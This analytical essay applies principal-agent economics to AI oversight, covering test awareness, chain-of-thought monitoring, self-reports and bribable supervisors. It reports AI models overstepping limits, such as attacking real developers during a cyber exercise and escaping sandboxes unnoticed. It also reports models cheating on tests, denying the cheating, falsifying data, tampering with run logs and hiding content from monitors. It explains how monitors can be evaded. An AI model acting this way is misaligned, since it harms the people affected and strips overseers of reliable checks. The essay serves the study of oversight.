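The principal must commit to its deployment policy to achieve maximal discipline, but not to screen. Chen and colleagues also considered a system that keeps its memory and faces a random number of tests. This approach works only if the principal commits, because it must sometimes deploy an untested system that would certainly misbehave. If the system can partly tell tests from real work, a principal that commits can still screen almost perfectly by running enough tests.

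The assumption that memory can be erased is the easiest of the model's assumptions to satisfy, since a developer can run many copies of a system from the same starting point. The assumption that there is only one real job is harder to accept. A system that misbehaved at random once in 10,000 jobs would pass 1,000 tests in a row 90 percent of the time, and then misbehave about 100 times in a million real jobs. The aligned system in the model also never makes mistakes. If it erred in 1 percent of tests, a principal that required 100 clean results would reject it 63 percent of the time. Finally, the principal must recognise a bad act when it sees one, which is difficult when people delegate work because they cannot judge it themselves.

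### Conduct when the monitor is off

American air pollution monitoring provides evidence of how people behave when they know the monitoring schedule. Many monitors under the Clean Air Act measured fine particles only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite measurements, which cover all six days, and found that the air over monitored areas held about 1.6 percent less particle pollution on days when the monitors ran. Weekend traffic cannot explain the difference, because monitoring days fall equally often on every day of the week.

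Zou found that pollution dropped on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The average gap between monitored and unmonitored days is small, and a satellite cannot identify which factory or driver polluted less. But the monitors alone could not have revealed the gap, because they took readings only on days when polluters had reason to be careful.

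Volkswagen's gap was far larger. Its diesel cars carried software that recognised the official laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on. The EPA alleged in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the third car, from another maker, generally met it. Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can all raise emissions, so the results did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating. The company offered technical explanations for more than a year before it admitted using the software. The road measurements showed regulators that the test result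 was a poor guide to emissions outside the test, but they needed further evidence to establish why.

### AI models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise a test, but AI models can learn to do this without anyone intending it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at noticing synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them.

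A model that often suspects it is being tested may still be unable to tell tests from real work. If it is just as suspicious during real work, any deterrent effect of the suspicion applies there too. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI. Six models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent of comparable cases from real programming work. Those models could tell the difference fairly often, though a model's written reasoning may not mention everything that influences it.

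The test measured whether the models respected warnings, and Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six did so less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. If suspecting a test simply made models behave better, they would have respected warnings more often in the test. Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model acts on its guess about what the test measures. When the model guessed correctly, it succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would mean ignoring the kind of text it should have heeded, it succeeded in only 22.8 percent.

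Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample. The cases where a model guessed wrong may also have been harder for other reasons. According to OpenAI, models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking models, even though it gave the wrong rate for each.

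An incident in AISI's testing shows that suspecting a test can also make a model more dangerous. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left its internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code.

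In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A developer therefore cannot dismiss bad conduct in a test by saying that the model thought nothing was real, and the researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence.

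### What test awareness does to Anthropic's conclusions

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their real-world behaviour harder for Anthropic to predict. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as its models improve, according to a statement quoted in denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*.

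Some encouraging test results are ambiguous. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Either better training or a greater ability to recognise tests would produce this fall. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar circumstances.

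Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and one of its supporting claims rests on the company's alignment tests. The commentator thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic considers this claim weaker for Mythos 5.2 because the model is more capable, but keeps the conclusion because it had more support than it needed. The other support comes from experience with earlier models, from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and from how Anthropic trained the current models. Experience with earlier models is strong support if it comes from real use, but much weaker if it comes from tests that those models also recognised.

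Anthropic has also tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested influences what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears to be connected to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 did so in 36 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

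### What would show that conduct differs

The most direct test would be to give a model the same tasks with and without signs that it is being tested, choosing at random which runs include those signs, and compare its behaviour. Detecting a small difference requires many runs. If a model misbehaved in 1 percent of runs that looked like tests and 3 percent of runs that looked real, researchers would need about 770 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The comparison also fails if the model recognises that the runs meant to look real are tests.

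Researchers can instead try to change what the model believes. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the model then behaved somewhat worse. This is evidence that awareness had been improving its behaviour. However, the intervention may also have disturbed other things, and some awareness may have survived. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, argues that outside evaluators need access to model internals for work like this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

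Redwood Research argues that, until someone has measured how differently a model behaves when unwatched, the value of a clean test result depends on how easily a misaligned model could have produced it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is misaligned. If a misaligned model would pass the tests only one time in ten, a pass lowers the estimate to about 1 percent. If it would pass eight times in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 8 percent.

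### Realistic tests, unannounced checks and samples of real use

Realistic tests can show what an agent does in situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and measured how well the models could tell the simulation from real deployment. In later tests, AISI found no model that began sabotage unprompted. When the test placed a model in the middle of a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The 7 percent is more informative than the absence of sabotage, because a model that recognised the test could have behaved well only because it was being tested.

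OpenAI reports that a test setting that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. To keep tests realistic, it builds some from real conversations with identifying details removed, but another model has to simulate the software tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the setting is a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic bases scenarios on real internal transcripts for the same reason, but does not consider realistic tests sufficient.

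OpenAI also gives AI auditors a large computing budget to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because the auditors keep changing the situation until something goes wrong.

Unannounced checks take place during real work, so the principal doesn't have to make a test look real. They measure how the agent behaves when it thinks it might be checked. If the agent believes the risk is 26 percent, a clean result shows that 26 percent is enough to deter it, but not what it would do at 5 percent. The principal can find out by checking less often on work where a violation would do little harm. A check the agent doesn't know about, like Zou's satellite, does show how it behaves when unwatched, but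 only until the agent learns of the check.

Samples of real use show how often ordinary failures happen in the conditions that matter, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. A user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview had a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but its most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use inside Anthropic.

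Rare failures are hard to find by sampling. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that happens once in 10,000 jobs, a principal must examine about 30,000 jobs, or about 60,000 if it recognises only half of the failures it reads. Safeguards that block bad acts also hide what the agent would have done next. A sample may reveal a failure only after the harm has happened, so a principal cannot rely on sampling for acts that would be unacceptable even once. It has to use tests for those, and it can check how far to trust the tests by comparing their results with real use on more common failures that can be measured in both.

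## Using the agent's own account

An agent already knows much of what its principal would need thousands of samples to find out. The contractor knows how deep the stone lies, and asking him takes almost no effort. But he may want the village to believe something else, and a village that realises this has to decide how much of his answer to believe.

### Reports the principal cannot check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased expert can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their expert knows the truth and sends the principal a message that nobody can verify and that does not itself affect either party's payoff. Economists call such messages cheap talk. The principal then makes a decision that affects them both.

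Suppose soft ground on the village's route needs some amount of extra gravel, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (the most it could need). The village considers every amount equally likely, but the contractor has dug test pits and knows the right amount. The village's loss is the square of its error, so ordering 0.2 too much is four times as bad as ordering 0.1 too much. The contractor makes money on gravel and wants the village to order 0.1 more than the road needs.

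An exact figure would not be credible. If the village believed it, the contractor would add 0.1. If the village then subtracted 0.1 from every figure, the contractor would add 0.2, and so on until the figures meant nothing. A vaguer statement can be credible, though. Let the contractor say only whether the right amount is above or below a cut-off, c. The village's best response is to order the middle of the range, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. The contractor will answer honestly on both sides only if it is indifferent at the cut-off itself, where it would like the village to order c + 0.1. That amount must lie halfway between the two possible orders:

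c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

The solution is c = 0.3. The village orders 0.15 if the contractor reports "below 0.3" and 0.65 if it reports "above 0.3". A contractor who knows that the road needs 0.25 would like an order of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below 0.3".

The contractor cannot credibly say anything more precise. Crawford and Sobel showed that in this kind of example each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would need a combined length of at least 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long.

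With no report, the village orders 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.083. The two-range report cuts the loss to 0.031. The report's vagueness also hurts the contractor, whose expected loss, judged by its own preferences, is 0.041 and would fall to 0.010 if it could bind itself to tell the truth.

### Letting the agent decide

The village could also let the contractor order the gravel. It would then get 0.1 too much every time, for a loss of 0.010, which is less than a third of its loss when it listens to the contractor and decides for itself. Wouter Dessein studied this choice in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). The comparison depends on the size of the bias:

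| Agent's bias | Loss with no report | Loss with the best report | Loss if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

If the contractor's bias is below 0.25, it can tell the village something useful, but the village always does better by letting the contractor decide. At 0.25 or more, the contractor can say nothing credible, but letting it decide is still better until the bias reaches about 0.29. At a bias of 0.27, for example, the contractor's decision is 0.27 too high, but it follows the ground and so is still better than an uninformed guess. Above about 0.29, the village does better by deciding alone.

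Dessein concludes that a principal should delegate when the agent's bias is small compared with the principal's own uncertainty. If the village knew the right amount to within a range of 0.2, it could order the middle of that range and lose only 0.0033 on average. It should then make the decision itself, even though the contractor's bias is still 0.1.

Limiting the agent's choices can work better than full delegation. If the village caps the contractor's order at 0.9, its expected loss falls from 0.010 to 0.0087. The cap matters only when the ground needs a lot of gravel, and it stops the contractor from ordering more than the road could need.

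All this assumes that the village knows how biased the contractor is. A principal that gives an agent authority because the agent's usual errors are small may be wrong about the agent's rare errors, and under squared loss one error of 1 is as bad as a hundred errors of 0.1.

### Reports the agent can withhold but not forge

Sometimes the agent has evidence that the principal can check. Suppose a laboratory has rated the contractor's stone from 1 to 5, and the contractor can show the village the certificate or withhold it, but cannot alter it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed why withholding it should not help the contractor.

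If the village assumed that hidden ratings were average, it would treat a missing certificate as a 3. Contractors with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The village would then realise that the remaining ratings averaged 2, so contractors with a 3 would show theirs as well. That would leave an average of 1.5, so contractors with a 2 would also come forward. In the end only contractors with a 1 would stay silent, and the village would infer their rating from their silence. It would learn every rating without ordering anybody to disclose it.

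In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this reasoning in the laboratory. In each round, one participant saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A second participant then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first participant earned more for a high guess.

Participants revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Those who withheld numbers expected this leniency and, on average, judged it correctly, so they gained by staying silent. Regular feedback made the guessers more sceptical. A purchasing department that handles hundreds of suppliers may get such feedback, but a village that builds a road once in ten years will not. The village would do better to decide beforehand to treat a missing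 certificate as a rating of 1.

Silence is weaker evidence if the agent may have nothing to show, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose half of contractors never had their stone tested and cannot prove it. Contractors with a 1 or a 2 can hide among them, and the stone of contractors who show no certificate would rate about 2.6 on average. Contractors with a 3 or better still gain by showing their certificates, so the process stops there. The village can restart it by making the test compulsory, because any contractor who shows no certificate must then be withholding it.

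### Advice from an AI system that may be hostile

The village knows roughly what its contractor wants, but a hospital that takes advice from an AI system may not know whether the system shares its aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a system that is either aligned and reports the truth, or misaligned and does as much harm as it can without contradicting the hospital's own data. The hospital chooses which facts about its patients to give the system.

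In the paper's example, 40 percent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without advice, the hospital treats nobody, because treating everybody would be worth an average of −0.2 per patient. The hospital then tells the AI system about a trait that 40 percent of patients have, and asks how the trait relates to the need for treatment.

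At best, the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, and the system reports this. The hospital gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the same patients need treatment, but the system reports that none of them do and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of the other 60 percent is 40 percent of all patients, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital treats everyone without the trait, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

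In Crawford and Sobel's model, the principal's scepticism limits how far the agent can mislead it. Here the limit comes from the records and from the hospital's choice of how many patients the advice can affect. Suppose the hospital picks a trait that 19 percent of patients have. The system can get those patients treated, rightly or wrongly, so the hospital gains or loses at most 0.19. The system cannot get the other 81 percent treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them, more than 40 percent of all patients, need treatment.

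When 21 percent of patients share the trait, the false report about the larger group becomes possible. Compared with the 19 percent trait, the best case rises only from 0.19 to 0.21, while the worst falls from −0.19 to −0.41. A little more information can therefore let the system make a much more harmful false report. If the hospital puts 60 percent of the weight on the best case, the 40 percent trait is worth nothing, and the 19 percent trait is worth about 0.04 per patient.

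Fudenberg and Liang conclude that the hospital should disclose traits that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, but not traits that distinguish among the other patients. The more weight the hospital puts on the worst case, the fewer patients it should let the advice affect.

Their worst case assumes a misaligned system that wants the exact opposite of what the hospital wants, knows the whole truth and meets a trait that happens to suit its purpose. A real system with a mild bias would do less damage. The model also leaves out learning from results, whereas a hospital would notice fairly soon if none of its patients improved. Their advice is most useful when results take years to appear, or when a single round of bad decisions would be a disaster.

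### Written reasoning as a report

Many AI models reason through a task in text before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, is an account the agent produces during the work instead of after it. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that developers should monitor a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave.

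They had two reasons to expect such signs. A model needs the text as working memory on hard tasks, and it tends to write its thoughts down on easier ones anyway. The first reason makes written reasoning better evidence than cheap talk. A contractor can say anything about gravel without making the job harder, but a model that leaves out steps it needs may fail at the task. The researchers acknowledged that monitoring would miss some misconduct and might not remain possible, so they recommended using it alongside other safeguards.

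In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) measured how much an AI system's written reasoning helps a monitor. Monitorability is the degree to which a principal can catch the system's misconduct from its actions, outputs and written reasoning. Their score for it reflects both how much misconduct a monitor catches and how much proper conduct it clears, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch all misconduct but be useless. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

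An agent's reasoning can reveal things that its actions cannot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly at safety research. Its actions may look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability. The card also describes simulated security exercises in which AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment. In the runs most likely to lead to such attacks, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the assignment allowed, but it often exceeded those limits. From the actions alone, AISI could not have told whether Astra had overlooked the limits or considered them and gone ahead. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, such attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500.

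An agent's account can also accurately record bad reasoning. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports on AISI's study of Mythos 5, which attacked real developers during a test. Whenever the model was wrong about its targets, it had concluded that real people were simulated. Careless errors would also have included simulated people mistaken for real ones. A reader who judged each justification separately might have accepted some of them, but together they reveal a bias.

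In May 2026 Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI writing in a personal capacity, was fairly satisfied with the state of oversight. Taylor thought people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, for instance from the systems' reasoning or their own admissions. But Taylor suspected that this was the easy version of the problem and that it would get harder with more capable models.

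### How well models control what they write

A monitor can rely on written reasoning only if the model cannot easily shape it. OpenAI and several universities tested this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is how often the model's reasoning follows the instruction.

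The results in March 2026 were reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives scores of 0.1 to 15.4 percent for 13 models. These included models from OpenAI and Anthropic and several that anyone can download, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. DeepSeek R1, one of the downloadable models, scored lowest. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had not misunderstood the task. Scores rose only slightly when the researchers told models that a monitor was reading.

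Two of the trends were also encouraging. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and further training seemed to reduce it. One small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten while it learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. But larger models had somewhat more control, and OpenAI said it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

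It soon rose. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, roughly 600 to 900 words, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol followed it 16.1 percent of the time and the older GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. These figures cannot be compared directly with the March scores, which did not hold the length of the reasoning fixed. When asked to alternate capital and small letters throughout a physics problem, Astra did so from the first word and got the answer right. GPT-5.5 used part of its reasoning to discuss whether it had to comply, and then did not follow the instruction.

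Astra's control also grew as reinforcement learning went on, reversing the earlier encouraging trend. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text in training, and found no sign that a change in the model's architecture was responsible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, traces control partly to reinforcement learning and partly to training on text that other models wrote. As models get better at predicting ordinary text, which is the aim of the first stage of training, they also get better at solving problems without writing anything down. OpenAI therefore expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

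According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), training that puts pressure on the reasoning text can make the problem worse, although some safety methods that do this may still be worth using. OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to its most advanced reasoning models.

Following an odd instruction about capital letters is quite different from concealing a plan. OpenAI calls the test a proxy that covers only a few kinds of control and could overstate or understate the others. Tests in which nobody asked Astra to change its reasoning are therefore more informative about ordinary use. At most reasoning lengths, Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than Sol, mainly because it wrote less and often left out what the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when both models reasoned at length, but not in every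 test. In one set of health questions, adding the patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons it gave in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion.

Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to monitor than Sol's. Part of that improvement was genuine, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test, OpenAI told both models to leak confidential figures secretly, and Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the leak.

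### What the British institute found in December

AISI tests models before release and has tracked several of the properties that monitors depend on. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned of the danger in May.

The clearest change is in how much a model can do without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before managed only problems of about 6 minutes. This weakens the first of the two reasons for trusting written reasoning, because a model does not need to write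 down steps it can do without writing. The times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that can do algebra this way may still need to write to plan a long piece of work.

AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked to, though this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI's figures cover only cases with explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models do this in ordinary use.

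A third experiment shows how much a principal can miss without access to the agent's reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

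According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline, reporting that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Whether ability implies intent

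OpenAI responds that these findings show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Financial Express paraphrases the company as denying that Astra routinely deceives users or ignores safety controls. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires. If it cannot, the risk would be limited mainly to tasks it can do without reasoning in text.

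The distinction is sound, because knowing how to falsify accounts does not make an accountant a fraud, and auditors need that knowledge to do their jobs. But a principal reads the agent's account partly in case the principal has misjudged the agent's intentions, and the account is less useful for checking this when the agent has more control over the text. OpenAI also reports some cases in which Astra tried to avoid monitoring merely because it knew it was being monitored, which OpenAI did not see with Sol.

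Some of the evidence that Astra behaves better depends on the same text. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning tends to contain less incriminating information. Missed misconduct could therefore explain part of the difference. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the monitor would have had to miss more than half of the misconduct by Astra that it would have caught in Sol, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor.

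Tests that score actions directly are better evidence on this point. OpenAI placed a message board with unauthorised instructions where the models would find it. Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs, while Astra never did. This result supports OpenAI's claim about this kind of conduct without relying on anything the model wrote about itself. OpenAI now thinks further declines of this size would probably soon make its present monitors much less able to detect many forms of misconduct. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good conduct carries over to unfamiliar situations.

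### Asking the agent what it did

A principal can also ask the agent after the work is finished whether it broke any rules. AISI tried this in July 2026 with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, after running each 475 times on security exercises. All five cheated in some runs. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models described this conduct as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked about it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that some acknowledged the actions but presented them as permitted. AISI does not take the cheating itself as proof that the models intended to deceive.

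When a model is asked whether it cheated, an admission is stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose a model cheats in 12.6 percent of runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that it admits half of its cheating and never confesses falsely. An admission then proves that it cheated, while a denial only lowers the chance that it did from 12.6 to about 6.7 percent, which is hardly enough to justify skipping an inspection.

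The written reasoning from the same runs was not much more reliable. When Sol cheated, its reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cases. If honest runs never look suspicious, finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning lowers the estimated probability that Sol cheated from 12.6 to about 5.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent of runs, and in 87 percent of those it had written no reasoning. Even if the text made every other case of cheating obvious, finding nothing suspicious would lower the estimate for Opus only to 8 percent.

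Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each step, so steps with no written reasoning are normal. Like the contractor who may never have had the stone tested, it may have nothing to disclose, so a principal cannot treat missing reasoning as an admission of wrongdoing. A developer could make such gaps unusual by requiring some written reasoning before any risky action, but this would not guarantee that the reasoning was candid. The Decoder describes a run in which Sol considered whether one action would break the rules, then took a different action that was also forbidden.

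Repeating the question may not help either, because an agent's second answer is not an independent check on its first. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, a far lower rate than Sol's 36 in 100. But OpenAI reports in the system card that when Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them.

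Poor self-reporting can be a reason to hold back a model. In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Financial Express summarises. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to its authorised tasks and accurately reporting what it had done.

A principal will usually learn more by asking for facts it can check than by asking for a verdict. An agent asked "Did you follow the rules?" can say yes by reading the rules generously. If the principal asks which files the agent changed and whose credentials it used, it can compare the answer with a log, and any omission from the answer counts against the agent because it must have had the information. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and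 other available evidence together.

Comparing the agent's account with the log is useful only if the agent cannot change the log. 凤凰网 reports that some of OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with that reasoning.

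## Relying on auditors, supervisors and automated monitors

Somebody has to read the log and compare it with the agent's account. The village has no engineer to do this, and the factory's manager cannot read every page its purchasing agent opens. Either can use a monitor, which may be a person, a firm or a piece of software. But the monitor is another agent whose work the principal cannot fully see. It may skip the checks or side with the agent it is supposed to watch.

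### A supervisor who can be bribed

The economist Jean Tirole added a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and agent. In an example from his *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to a principal who cannot judge quality. If the principal can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, paying the engineer a fixed salary is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, any pay cut for a bad report gives the two of them a reason to hide the faults and share the money they save. The engineer's reports then become useless to the principal, who has no other evidence of quality.

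Tirole's 1986 model shows what it costs to prevent such collusion when the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. Suppose a road costs the contractor 60 to build on easy ground and 100 on hard ground, and the two are equally likely. Only the contractor knows which it is. A village that wants the road in either case has to pay 100, which leaves the contractor a rent of 40 on easy ground. Now suppose the village hires a supervisor for 5, who finds proof half the time when the ground is easy. With proof, the village pays only 60. This happens one time in four, so an honest supervisor saves the village 10 on average, or 5 after wages.

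The contractor would pay up to 40 to keep the proof hidden. To match that, the village must offer the supervisor 40 for handing it over, which costs 10 on average and uses up the whole saving. But a bribe is usually worth less to the supervisor than it costs the contractor, because both have to keep it secret. If a bribe of 40 is worth only 24 to the supervisor, a reward of 24 is enough. That reward costs the village 6 on average, which also covers the supervisor's wage, leaving 4 of the saving.

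A supervisor who did not mind risk could pay the village 5 in advance for the job and its occasional reward of 40, and the village would do as well as with an honest supervisor. The supervisor in Tirole's model dislikes risk and would want compensation for bearing it. The village could also cut the contractor's gain from lying from 40 to 20 by ordering only half the road whenever the contractor claimed that the ground was hard, but it would then get only half a road when the ground really was hard. Tirole argues that the threat of collusion limits the incentives an organisation can use and pushes it towards impersonal rules.

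The favours need not involve money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told managers little. People who work together for years have more chances to exchange favours. Tirole argues that this helps explain why governments move civil servants between posts and firms hire outside consultants.

Rewarding a supervisor for bad news creates a different danger if the supervisor can make the news up. The supervisor can then threaten an honest agent with a false report and demand money to withhold it (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2006). Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun conclude that a well-designed organisation may tolerate some bribery but never extortion, because a bribe still costs the guilty agent something, while extortion punishes good behaviour. Their main advice is to make evidence hard to fake.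 In the road example, the village should pay the supervisor for a soil sample instead of an unsupported report.

A principal that does the monitoring itself avoids bribery, but the agent has to trust it not to invent offences and collect the fines. Khalil, Lawarree and Scott (2013), in *Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information*, find that the two problems are equally costly if the evidence arrives after the work is done. A principal with private evidence is believed only if it gives the fine away, for example to charity, while a principal with a bribable monitor has to pass the fine on to the monitor as a reward. If half of agents are highly productive, evidence about whether an agent is one of them is worth using only if it is right more than two thirds of the time.

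The principal's own monitoring is better than a bribable monitor's if the evidence arrives early enough to change the size of the job. The principal can then penalise the agent by making the job smaller. This also reduces the principal's output, so the principal has no reason to invent evidence. A bribable monitor doesn't care how large the job is, so changing its size doesn't discourage bribery.

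### Testing the monitor

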